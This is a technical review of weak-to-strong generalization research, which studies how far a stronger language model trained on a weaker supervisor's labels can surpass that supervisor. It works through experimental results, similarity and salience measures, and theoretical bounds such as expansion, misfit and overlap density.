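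After enough epochs, GPT-2 XL scored below its supervisor's 90.95%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the large model's capacity to overfit to the weak labels. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because a perfect copy would score exactly 90.95%. The student scores lower only if it introduces more errors than it corrects. This can easily happen when the supervisor is so accurate, because it has about ten correct answers for every wrong one. Even if the student corrected half of the supervisor's errors, it would still score lower if it got just over 5% of the supervisor's correct answers wrong.

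Repeated training on the same 4,000 examples may cause such losses through ordinary memorization. OpenAI's reward models trained for only one epoch and had far less opportunity to memorize, so the decline in GPT-2 XL may have a partly different cause from the decline in their accuracy. The supervisors in this experiment were also above 90% accurate, compared with test accuracies of roughly 60% to 72% in OpenAI's preference experiment, so students had much less room to improve and much more room to decline.

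### Similarity before training as a predictor

If predictable errors limit the student, knowing in advance how much the two models' errors overlap should help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tests whether the similarity between the supervisor and the untrained student predicts how much the student gains.

Plain agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. The study therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

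similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the models score 70% and 60% on yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 42% of questions and both wrong on 12%, so the expected agreement is 54%. If they agree on 72%, their similarity is (0.72 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or 0.39. Similarity is 0 for models with independent errors and 1 for identical models. The study's version uses the probabilities the models give to each answer, so an answer given with low probability counts for less than one given with high probability.

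The experiment paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the original classification datasets. Students trained with a version of the confidence loss, so they probably copied fewer errors than naive students would have. The average accuracies over all 180 runs were:

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
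| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the ceiling gets right | 89.2% |

Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, so similarity accounts for about 72% of the variation in gain. Gain here means the student's average 7.4-point improvement over its own untrained accuracy, not its 3.3-point lead over the supervisor. A student that starts near chance on a task will have little in common with a good supervisor and plenty of room to improve, so low similarity can go with large gains even if dissimilar errors don't help.

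The researchers repeated the analysis while controlling for the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the untrained student, and the correlation shrank to −0.35. Similarity then accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. The correlation is still statistically significant (*p* < 0.01), but the 180 runs reuse the same seven models and 15 datasets, so they provide less evidence than 180 independent runs would. The researchers say they have shown correlation, not causation. To show causation, they would need to make a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

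The researchers propose that a student gains partly from *complementary knowledge*, meaning things the supervisor knows and the student doesn't. They tested this on questions that either the supervisor or the ceiling, but not both, answered correctly. The trained student got 71.9% of the questions right when only the ceiling was correct, and these answers must have come from the student's own abilities. It got 42.2% right when only the supervisor was correct, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

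The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would get 50%. The ceiling and the student are also separate training runs of the same model, and such runs often answer borderline questions differently even without any new knowledge.

On average in the table, the supervisor alone was right on just 2.9% of questions and the ceiling model alone on 10.0%. Multiplying each share by the student's accuracy on those questions gives a rough estimate of their contribution to its score, about 1.2 percentage points for the first group and 7.2 for the second. Most of what distinguished the student from its supervisor was therefore ability that training on true labels would also have brought out.

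The same figures suggest that these students rejected at least about a third of their supervisors' errors. The supervisors were wrong on 20.8% of all questions, and the students corrected them on at least 7.2% of all questions.

The study treats 89.2% as a higher ceiling that better training might reach. To reach it, the student would have to choose correctly between the supervisor's answer and the ceiling model's whenever they disagree. The supervisor was right on only about a fifth of the questions that the ceiling model got wrong, so following the supervisor in every disagreement would introduce many more errors than it corrected.

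### Student size and dissimilar errors

In OpenAI's main experiments, the larger the student was, the less closely it copied its supervisor. PGR on classification may have risen with student size because larger students knew more about the tasks, or because they had more trouble learning a small model's mistakes.

The experiments with altered labels show that the predictability of errors matters even with the same student and label accuracy. The correlation with similarity supports this, and student size can't explain much of it because all the students were about the same size. Randomly flipped labels are one way to separate the effect of size from that of dissimilar errors, because no student of any size can predict the flips. If PGR still rises with student size on such labels, difficulty in copying the supervisor can't be the reason.

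*Great Models Think Alike* also compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that larger students agree less with a supervisor. OpenAI kept the supervisor fixed while the student grew, so the two models became less alike in ability, whereas the 130-model comparison matched each model with others about as accurate as itself. If supervisors and students improve at the same pace, their errors may overlap more even though the capability gap stays the same.

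The tendency of larger students to make errors unlike their supervisor's might also not hold when the supervisors are people, if larger models are better at predicting human mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that, if two students are equally good at the task, the one that imitates its supervisor better will generalize worse under naive finetuning. A larger student could then be more capable at the task and still recover a smaller share of the gap.

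## What the student already knows about the task

Burns and colleagues suggest that when a student rejects a wrong label and gives the right answer, that answer comes from pretraining. A model that can write complicated code should already have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only need to indicate which of its many abilities to use. If so, gains should be large when the task is *salient* to the student, meaning easy to extract from its existing representations, and small when the student has to learn the task from the labels.

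Salience has no agreed definition, and Burns and colleagues list finding one as an open problem. Unless researchers can measure salience separately from PGR, a task counts as salient whenever the student does well on it, and the explanation becomes circular.

### Zero-shot and few-shot accuracy

The simplest measure is to prompt the model to do the task. Burns and colleagues did this on seven language datasets, three of them about moral judgment and the rest about science, reading and social situations. Each prompt described the task in a sentence or two and asked the model to respond with 1 or 0. A five-shot version also included five labeled examples.

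Five-shot prompting with either weak or true labels worked poorly for most model sizes and much better for the largest. With true labels, five-shot prompting of the largest models was competitive with finetuning on many tasks. Five examples can't teach a model much science, so these models must already have had most of the knowledge they needed. This fits the rise in PGR with student size on language classification. But prompts with weak labels did worse than those with true labels, so wrong labels can lower performance even when a short prompt is enough to convey the task.

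High zero-shot accuracy is good evidence that a model can do a task, but low accuracy is much weaker evidence that it can't. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 base models on three tasks: checking solutions to mathematics problems, spotting common misconceptions, and choosing the better of two chatbot responses. Even with a highly optimized prompt, zero-shot accuracy was often no better than guessing.

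The researchers then had the models produce their own labels. Their procedure starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. It searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other (two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right). On the mathematics and misconceptions tasks, these labels worked as well as true ones, so the models already had nearly all the ability that true labels could bring out, even though their zero-shot scores didn't show it.

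On chatbot responses, the models' own labels worked better than labels from individual human annotators. This counts against the idea that reward modeling has a low PGR because language models lack a clear concept of a better response. Llama 3 70B's concept was coherent enough to find without labels, at least on this dataset. OpenAI's preference data and models may have been different.

### Linear probes

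A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model stays frozen. High probe accuracy means a weighted sum of the activations is enough to do the task. Burns and colleagues trained probes on the final activations, just before the output layer, and averaged the results over a subset of the language datasets.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model, true labels | 72% |
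| Finetuning on weak labels, then a probe with true labels | 78% |
| Full finetuning on true labels | 82% |

The 10-point gap between the first and last rows shows that the base model's final activations don't represent most of these tasks in a fully linear way. Finetuning on weak labels closed 6 points of that gap, even though some of the labels were wrong. The probe in the middle row was noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student, so the student's activations contained information about the right answers that its output layer did not use.

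The probe that reached 78% needed true labels, so this is not a weak-to-strong result. Burns and colleagues suggest that something similar might be possible without true labels, by finetuning on weak labels to make the task more linear and then using weak labels again to find the right probe. The 78% also doesn't show that the task was salient before finetuning, because weak labels contain information about the task, and finetuning on them may have built part of the representation that the probe used.

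A probe can underestimate what a model has learned about a task if the information is in an earlier layer or in a nonlinear form. It can also make that information look easier to elicit than it is, because a probe trained on true labels can find a faint feature that a student trained only on weak labels would miss.

The students in the ImageNet experiment were linear classifiers on frozen features, so their ceilings are also probe accuracies. The student with the higher ceiling had the lower PGR, so probe accuracy is not a direct substitute for PGR.

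### Pretraining leakage

A task may be salient to a model only because the model has already seen examples of people doing it. Burns and colleagues think the GPT-4 family's pretraining data very likely contained science questions much like those in SciQ. They call this problem *pretraining leakage*. Abilities that a model learns without such examples might be harder to elicit, and superhuman abilities would have to be learned that way.

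Burns and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because prompts may work especially well for tasks that a model predicts are likely to appear in text. If that is right, the strong five-shot results for the largest models are a poor guide to tasks that nobody has written about.

Leakage can't explain every gain, because the DINO students in the ImageNet experiment beat AlexNet without any earlier training on category labels. Their pretraining had evidently made image categories easy to read from their features. A more direct test for language models would be to remove the relevant text from a model's pretraining data and repeat the weak-to-strong experiment.

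### Training reward models on the response texts

Prompts and probes only measure salience, so researchers have to change it to find out whether it affects PGR. Burns and colleagues tried this on reward modeling, where naive PGR was about 10%. Earlier work had found that language models trained on online reviews develop a clear internal representation of sentiment, even without sentiment labels. The team hoped that training on chatbot responses would similarly make response quality more salient.

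Before the weak-to-strong step, each student trained to predict the text of the conversations and responses in the preference dataset. This is called *generative finetuning*. The student saw both the preferred and the rejected responses, with nothing to indicate which was which. It then trained on weak labels as usual.

Generative finetuning improved both the students and the ceiling models, so Burns and colleagues applied it to both before computing PGR. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points against the higher ceiling. When they also stopped training at the best point according to true labels, which is not possible in practice, PGR reached about 30% to 40%, which is competitive with the results on language and chess.

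In the main version, the supervisor did not get the generative finetuning step, and this alone could raise PGR. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61.2% and the ceiling 72%, for a PGR of 10%. If generative finetuning makes the student and the ceiling each 1.5 points more accurate, PGR doubles to 2.7/13.5, or 20%. If the supervisor also improved by 1.5 points, PGR would stay at 10%.

Burns and colleagues also ran this comparison, giving generative finetuning to supervisors as well as students, and PGR still rose. That version is better evidence that the finetuning helped students make use of weak labels. It doesn't prove that salience was the reason, since the finetuning may also have made the models more familiar with the conversation format.

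The response texts could also leak information. Some may have come from people or from models stronger than the student, so the student could have learned from them what a good response looks like. Including the rejected responses keeps the preference labels hidden but doesn't remove this problem. A developer supervising a superhuman model would have no responses from people or models more capable than the student. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with responses only from weaker models.

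### Salience and competing tasks on chess

The chess results are hard to reconcile with a simple salience explanation. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, and larger models solved more puzzles without finetuning. If chess was therefore more salient to larger models, PGR should have risen with student size, but it fell.

Part of the answer may be that pretraining made a slightly different task salient, namely predicting what a good human player would do next, including any oversights.

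The wrong labels probably matter more. Finetuning on correct moves for only easy puzzles raised the models' average accuracy above zero-shot, but not their accuracy on the hardest puzzles. So correct labels could draw out some chess ability even when they covered only easy puzzles. A weak supervisor's wrong moves may follow their own patterns, which a student can learn.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task designed to make label-free elicitation fail. In each pair of poems, the one that mentions the word "sun" counts as better. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and its own labels led to accuracy no better than guessing. The rule is simple, so a few correct labels would probably have revealed it. A model may be able to do a task without assuming that it is the intended one, and labels help by showing which task is intended.

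*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests what happens when another feature competes with the right answer. The researchers added features to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most elicitation methods lost over 10 points of accuracy with a sycophancy feature. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with a punctuation feature, and within 2 points with a grammatical tense feature. The researchers hypothesize that sycophancy is more salient to the model than the other two. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, had already found that methods that search a model's activations without labels tend to find the most prominent feature, whether or not it represents knowledge.

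Larger models may also be quicker to adopt an unintended task. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) put film reviews with reversed sentiment labels into prompts. Small models kept answering with the usual labels, while larger models often followed the reversed ones. Following the labels was the right behavior in that test, but in weak-to-strong training it could lead a student to follow wrong labels instead of using what it knows.

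Explaining the chess results by salience therefore requires comparing the intended task with everything else that fits the labels. The explanation also can't rest on larger students getting better at playing like their supervisors, because agreement with the supervisor fell as student size increased. Larger students may have combined their own chess ability with the supervisor's habits in a way that produced new wrong moves.

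PGR also depends on the ceiling, which is the student's performance after training on true labels. As a model grows, it may solve more puzzles unaided, but the ceiling may rise even more. PGR can then fall because the ability that is easy to bring out, though larger, is a smaller share of the whole.

These additions make salience compatible with the chess result, but only after the fact. Replacing the supervisor's wrong moves with random legal ones, while keeping the share of correct labels the same, would test the role of competing patterns. If larger students then recovered more of the gap, the pattern in the wrong moves was part of the problem. If PGR still fell with size, competition from the supervisor's error patterns would not explain the decline.

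### Gains over the course of pretraining

If students draw on what they learned in pretraining, weak-to-strong gains should be absent early in pretraining and appear later. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a mathematical model and hundreds of saved checkpoints from two language models.

The mathematical model reduces a task to a single direction in a space of *d* dimensions. The true answer for an input *x* is *f*(*v*\* · *x*), where *v*\* is the true direction and *f* is a fixed curve. The supervisor uses the same formula with a less accurate direction, and the student adjusts its own direction step by step to match the supervisor's answers. The curve has no overall linear or quadratic trend, which makes the task hard to learn from scratch.

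In a high-dimensional space, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to *v*\*. If the number of training examples grows only in proportion to *d*, a student that starts from a random direction makes almost no progress, even with true labels. Pretraining provides a better start. Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which unlabeled inputs vary most. Within this model, salience is the overlap between that direction and *v*\*.

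With enough overlap, the student starts in what they call an *effective region*, where training on weak labels pulls it toward the truth despite the supervisor's bias. They prove that, apart from a term that vanishes as *d* grows,

expected squared distance from *v*\* ≤ *k*(2 − 2*τ*) + (1 − *k*)*D*

Here *τ* is the smallest overlap with *v*\* inside the region, and *k* starts at 1 and shrinks with each training step. *D* depends on the supervisor's bias and the size of the training steps. The bound falls and then levels off toward *D*, so better pretraining can't remove the limit set by a biased supervisor.

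The bound alone doesn't show that the student beats the supervisor. The student stays inside the region, so it is closer to the truth than any supervisor outside the region, but a supervisor inside could be closer than the student. The region guaranteed by the proof is also small. For three example curves, it reaches only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth, depending on the curve, whereas in simulations it reached about 50 degrees.

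One simulation used a supervisor whose overlap with the truth was 0.5. A student that started at 0.1 never caught up. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 did better than the supervisor, but they were already closer to the truth before they saw any weak labels. Another simulation gives stronger evidence because, with a suitable step size, a student that began farther from the truth than its supervisor finished closer to it.

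For the language models, Yao and colleagues used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with 1-billion-parameter models from the same families as supervisors. The tasks involved preferences about helpful and harmless responses. The researchers trained each student for one epoch on 4,000 weakly labeled comparisons and averaged its accuracy over five runs.

Student accuracy started low, rose, and then leveled off, though it kept fluctuating. The Pythia students essentially failed to beat their supervisor over the first 15 or so checkpoints. Those checkpoints cover only a small part of pretraining, because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start. The fifteenth comes at step 4,000 of 143,000, less than 3% of the way through.

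This supports the claim that pretraining matters, but it doesn't isolate salience. Even when trained on true labels, a barely pretrained 7-billion-parameter model may be worse at the task than the 1-billion-parameter supervisor, which would leave no performance gap to recover. Yao and colleagues trained ceiling models, but they chart the students' accuracy against the supervisor's and don't report PGR. They therefore show when students begin to beat the supervisor, but not whether pretraining raises the share of the gap that students recover.

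They also compare the accuracy of a linear probe trained on true labels with the ordinary language-modeling loss as predictors of student accuracy. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that each predictor accounts for.

| Students and task | Linear probe | Language-modeling loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpful | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmless | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpful | 0.44 | 0.45 |
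| OLMo, harmless | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases and about as good in the fourth. The probe figures cover the first 50 checkpoints, when both probe and student accuracy were rising, so some correlation was likely regardless. The paper is also unclear about how the students were trained. Its main text describes a linear output layer on a frozen model, but its appendix refers to finetuning the models. If the models were frozen, each student was itself a linear probe trained on weak labels, so a close match with a probe trained on true labels is not surprising.

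Yao and colleagues attribute the fluctuations at later checkpoints to errors in the weak labels, but differences between the checkpoints could also be responsible. Wen, Wu and colleagues gave OLMo3-32B simple arithmetic questions after examples whose answers happened to form the sequence 1, 2, 3. To answer correctly, the model had to do the arithmetic instead of continuing the sequence. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

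Finetuning results also varied between checkpoints. After the same mathematics training, a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and one at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. Wen, Wu and colleagues did not train on weak labels, so their results don't show that PGR fluctuates similarly. If the ceilings of Yao and colleagues' later checkpoints rose and fell with the students' scores, the checkpoints would be a more likely cause of the fluctuation than the weak labels.

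## Which assumptions about the task make improvement provable

Several groups have proved that a student trained only on weak labels must beat its supervisor when the task and the models meet certain conditions. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the student may still beat its supervisor when one of them fails.

A student's success also doesn't show that a theorem's conditions held, since the student could have succeeded under other conditions. Showing that they held requires measuring them separately, which only some of these groups attempted.

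### Similar examples with conflicting labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student will correct errors that it can't copy without getting other labels wrong. Their example uses film reviews and a crude rule as the supervisor. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative in the reverse case. A review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden" is negative, but the rule labels it positive. The rule correctly labels a paraphrase that says "a horrible burden". A student that gives paraphrases the same answer has to contradict one of the two labels.

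When a student gives a single answer for a group of paraphrases whose labels conflict, which labels it contradicts depends on how many are correct and how many are wrong. Suppose the supervisor labels ten negative reviews, which form two groups of five paraphrases, and mislabels one review in each group. The student's answer for each group must then contradict either the four correct labels or the wrong one.

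| Student's answers | Weak labels contradicted | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups negative | 2 | 0 |
| One negative, one positive | 5 | 5 |
| Both groups positive | 8 | 10 |

The student fits the weak labels best by calling both groups negative, which corrects both errors. If the two mislabeled reviews were paraphrases only of each other, the labels would still be 80% accurate, but the student could call that pair positive, match all ten labels and copy both errors.

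Expansion is the condition that separates these two cases. Take all the examples with the same true answer, and let α be the share that the supervisor gets wrong. Two examples are neighbors if they are similar in some chosen sense, such as being paraphrases. A student is robust on an example if it gives all the neighbors the same answer. Now take any sufficiently large set *U* of correctly labeled examples that some possible student answers correctly and robustly. Expansion with constant *c* means that

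share of wrong labels with a neighbor in *U* > *c* × share of correct labels in *U*

In the first grouping, each group has half of the correct labels and half of the wrong ones, so *c* can be almost 1. In the second, the wrong labels have no correct neighbors, so no positive *c* works.

The theorem also requires α to be below one half. The student may contradict the weak labels, or fail to be robust, on at most (1 − α + 3*c*α)/4 of the examples. Then

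student error ≤ disagreement with weak labels + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) × non-robust share

For the student that calls both groups negative, disagreement and α are both 0.2 and the non-robust share is zero. With *c* close to 1, the bound is about 0.1, half the supervisor's error. The student's real error is zero, so the bound is loose. More generally, a fully robust student provably beats its supervisor if it disagrees with less than a fraction 1.5*c*α of the labels.

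Lang and colleagues measured expansion on IMDb film reviews. The student was a linear classifier on frozen embeddings from SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into vectors. They generated neighbors with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4, trained the student five times and kept the lowest expansion they found.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
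| Supervisor error | 11% | 33% |
| Upper bound on student error | 5% | 37% |
| Student error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The bound correctly distinguishes the class where even the worst run improved from the class where the worst run did not. Average accuracy on positive reviews rose from 67.1% to 69.1%, but this is not a clear change because the standard deviation across runs was 4.6 points.

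This does measure the assumption, but only on one dataset and with a word rule rather than a language model as the supervisor, and the calculation needs true labels. Lang and colleagues couldn't search every possible set *U*, so the true *c* may be lower. They also left the non-robust share out of the bounds, which makes the bounds too optimistic.

Expansion depends on the student as well as the task. A student given only word counts reproduced the rule exactly on the 6% of reviews the rule covered, but scored 50.1% on the full test set. The SentenceBERT student, trained on the same labels, scored 81.8%, compared with 89.4% when trained on true labels. A second theorem covers examples that the supervisor leaves unlabeled, such as the other 94% of reviews. It bounds the student's error on those examples if they have enough neighbors among both the correctly and the wrongly labeled ones.

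### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a simpler result for tasks where the answer is a number. It assumes nothing about the supervisor, but it has four conditions:

- The error is the mean squared difference between predictions and true values.
- The student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and chooses from a convex set of functions, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in it. Linear functions qualify.
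- The target is *realizable*, so one of those functions gives the true answer on every input.
- The student finds the function closest to the weak labels over all possible inputs, not just a finite sample.

Misfit here is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. Under these conditions,

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

The proof treats each function as a point, with mean squared difference as the squared distance between points. The student is the point nearest to the supervisor in the convex set, which also contains the truth. Suppose the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth met at less than 90 degrees. A small step toward the truth would then bring the student closer to the supervisor without leaving the set, which is impossible because the student is already the nearest point in it. The angle is therefore at least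 90 degrees, and by the law of cosines the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

Suppose a student has to give two inputs the same score. The true scores are 4 and 4, and the supervisor predicts 6 and 4. The student's closest fit is 5 and 5. In mean squared error, supervisor error is 2, misfit is 1 and student error is 1, the most the bound allows. Because the target is realizable, the ceiling's error is zero, so PGR in squared error is at least misfit divided by supervisor error, which is 0.5 here.

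Now suppose the true scores are 4 and 3, which this student can't represent, and the supervisor predicts 6 and 3. The student answers 4.5 for both. Supervisor error is 2 and misfit is 2.25, so the formula would require a negative student error. The student's actual error is 1.25, which is still lower than the supervisor's. But if the supervisor were perfect, the student would answer 3.5 for both inputs and do worse than the supervisor. Without realizability, misfit can accompany either a gain or a loss.

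Anyone can measure misfit without true labels, but that isn't enough to establish a gain, because the bound also assumes realizability, which unlabeled data can't confirm. Li and Cai's construction includes one world in which the student's squared error is higher than the supervisor's, so at least one of the four conditions must fail there.

Disagreement with the weak labels raises the bound on student error in Lang and colleagues' theorem, whereas misfit lowers it in Charikar and colleagues' theorem. The results are compatible because Charikar and colleagues' student already fits the weak labels as closely as it can, so any remaining misfit is unavoidable. Lang and colleagues' theorem also covers students that disagree with the weak labels more than they have to, including where those labels are correct.

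Charikar and colleagues also allow for a target that is only nearly realizable. If the best available function has a squared error of ε, the bound grows by a term proportional to √ε, plus terms for the limited sample. Because of the square root, even a small ε can loosen the bound noticeably. For example, an ε of 0.01 gives a √ε of 0.1.

Charikar and colleagues tested the bound on two language tasks. In one, BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, learned to score student essays on six qualities, such as grammar and vocabulary, from the predictions of smaller BERT models. In the other, CamemBERT-large, with 335 million parameters, learned to rate French reviews of public services. Gain generally tracked misfit in both tasks, but they show this in plots without giving a correlation.

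In their published figures for molecular data, gain and misfit match less closely. On one dataset, ESOL, misfit was larger than the supervisor's entire error for four of the eight supervisors, so gain and misfit can't have been equal. In a simulation, they made the model with the worse representation the student. Misfit then matched the amount by which the student's error exceeded its supervisor's. Misfit alone therefore doesn't show which of the two models is better.

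### Cross-entropy and the direction of training

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the bound to a wider family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a convex class and a realizable target,

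student cross-entropy ≤ supervisor cross-entropy − KL(student ‖ supervisor)

The theorem holds for students that minimize KL(student ‖ supervisor). Naive finetuning on soft labels minimizes KL(supervisor ‖ student), which is a different objective because KL divergence is asymmetric, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The convexity assumption also fails for logistic classifiers, because the average of two usually isn't another logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted average of *k* classifiers. This adds an error term to the bound, proportional to √(number of classes/*k*). The guarantee still applies only to cross-entropy, not accuracy, and a student could lower its cross-entropy just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers.

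In the language experiments, GPT-2 supervised GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL on BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon reviews. The pretrained models stayed frozen, and each student was an average of 100 classifiers. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. On all four datasets, larger students had more misfit and lower loss, though three students per dataset are too few to show much about how strong this relationship is. On three of the four datasets, accuracy never fell as student size increased.

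The inequality did not hold, because misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju identify a lack of realizability as one significant reason. When they trained the students on true labels, a substantial test loss remained, so the students evidently could not represent the target. They then scored the supervisor and student against the ceiling's predictions, which are realizable by construction, instead of the true labels, and gain and misfit matched much better. This result supports the geometry of the proof, but not the claim that these tasks meet its conditions.

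The researchers also checked realizability, a sufficient condition for improvement, in these experiments. It didn't hold, but the students still improved.

### Errors that the student's features can reproduce

When a linear student meets the conditions of the misfit bound, the supervisor's squared error splits exactly into the student's error and the misfit. The student copies the part of the supervisor's error that its features can reproduce, and the rest becomes misfit. PGR is the misfit's share of the total, so it depends on how much of the supervisor's error the student's features can reproduce.

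*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the two models' internal representations to predict the gain. In its analysis, the supervisor is a ridge regression on fixed features, which is a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. The weights depend on the labels as well as the features, so the same pair of models can have different errors and gains on different tasks. The similarity measure in *Great Models Think Alike* compares the models' answers instead of their representations.

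It is reasonable to assume fixed features for a linear classifier on a frozen model, but full finetuning changes the features, as Burns and colleagues' linear probes showed. The student's initial features therefore don't fully determine what it can do after training.

### Examples with both easy and hard patterns

A strong student might also learn to use a pattern that its supervisor can't, if that pattern often appears in the same examples as one the supervisor can use. For instance, a supervisor might recognize the word "boring" in a film review but miss sarcasm, and the student might learn to recognize sarcasm from reviews that contain both. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, call the proportion of examples that contain both kinds of pattern the *overlap density*.

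| Review contains | Supervisor's label | Role for the student |
|---|---|---|
| "Boring" only | Usually right | Teaches the easy pattern |
| "Boring" and sarcasm | Usually right | Teaches what sarcasm indicates |
| Sarcasm only | Often wrong | Where the student can correct the supervisor |

Shin and colleagues assume that every example's features divide into easy and hard ones, and that the supervisor can't use the hard ones at all. They also assume that its error rate is much lower on examples with an easy pattern (ε₁) than on examples without one (ε₂). Their theorem builds on Lang and colleagues' expansion condition, this time between wrongly labeled hard-only examples and correctly labeled examples with both patterns. Within one true class, it bounds the student's error on hard-only examples:

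student error ≤ *D* + ε₂ − 2*c*ε₂(1 − *d* − *r*)

*D* is the share of hard-only examples on which the student disagrees with the weak labels. Among the correctly labeled examples with both patterns, *d* is the share on which the student disagrees with the supervisor, and *r* is the share on which the student isn't robust. If the supervisor gets 40% of hard-only examples wrong, *c* is 0.8, *D* is 0.4, and *d* and *r* are both zero, the bound is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.64, or 16%.

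The student can learn the hard pattern only from examples that contain both the easy and hard patterns, so the number of these examples matters more than the size of the dataset. In a simulation with very few of them, the student sometimes did badly even on easy patterns. As their share grew, the student's accuracy rose and eventually approached the ceiling model's.

Real datasets don't come with these categories marked. Shin and colleagues treat examples on which the supervisor has low confidence as hard-only. Among the rest, they treat those whose representations resemble the hard-only ones as having both patterns. They then vary the number of these examples in the training data. In experiments where one pretrained model supervises a more capable one, they report that gains correspond to overlap density.

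Changing the data gives better evidence than inferring overlap from a good result, but the method for detecting overlap is indirect. A supervisor may have low confidence because a question is ambiguous, not because it contains a pattern that only the student can use. Adding examples on which the supervisor is confident may also make the labels more accurate, which would help the student even if overlap didn't matter.

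Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze a similar mixture of data but follow the student through training by gradient descent. Each artificial example imitates an image with three patches, two containing signals related to the label and one containing random noise. Some examples have only easy signals, some only hard ones, and some both.

The hard signal for a given label can appear as a vector *v* or as its opposite, −*v*. The supervisor is linear, so if *v* raises its score for the correct label, −*v* lowers it by the same amount. Every linear supervisor is therefore right exactly half the time on hard-only examples. The student has a nonlinear layer and can use separate filters to detect *v* and −*v*, so it can represent the correct answer everywhere.

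Among other conditions, the proof requires easy signals to be strong or common enough that both models learn them first. The share of examples with both signals must also be at least a large constant times the share with only hard ones. Oh and colleagues find two different outcomes:

- **When data are scarce,** the student can fit the weak labels, including the wrong ones, and still reach near-optimal test error. It does so by memorizing the noise in individual examples, which does little harm on new ones. Below a certain amount of data, this memorization does harm its predictions.
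- **When data are abundant,** the student reaches almost zero test error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the weak labels. In simulations, training until it fit every label brought its error back to about the supervisor's level.

The second outcome resembles the rise and decline that Burns and colleagues saw on language tasks and reward modeling. But a student could follow the same course for other reasons, such as starting with useful knowledge and gradually losing it, so the resemblance doesn't show that language data have this structure.

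### How well the three task families fit the assumptions

In this table, "measured" means that researchers tested the assumption itself, whether or not it held. "Plausible" and "doubtful" are judgments based on how the tasks work and how Burns and colleagues trained their models.

| Assumption | Language classification | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion between correct and wrong labels | Measured on one sentiment dataset: 0.85 and 0.50 | Doubtful: moving one piece can change the best move | Plausible for clear preferences, which small rewordings rarely reverse |
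| Supervisor is wrong less than half the time for each true answer | Plausible, unless the supervisor strongly favors one answer | Doubtful: a weak supervisor may solve under half of the puzzles | Plausible: there are two answers, and the order of the responses is arbitrary |
| Target is realizable | Measured on four datasets: not met | Doubtful: ceilings kept rising with model size, so smaller students fell short | Doubtful: a single score can't represent every mix of criteria |
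| Convex class and reversed KL loss | Doubtful: the main runs used full finetuning and the ordinary loss | Doubtful: hard labels make the reversed loss infinite | Doubtful: the student trained with the ordinary loss |
| Easy and hard patterns appear together and agree | Plausible: Shin and colleagues' indirect test supports it | Doubtful: the best move may be the one that looks wrong | Doubtful: an easy cue such as length can favor the worse response |
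| Features stay fixed | Plausible: frozen models gave similar results | Doubtful: the model learns to write moves | Plausible: a linear layer can produce the score |

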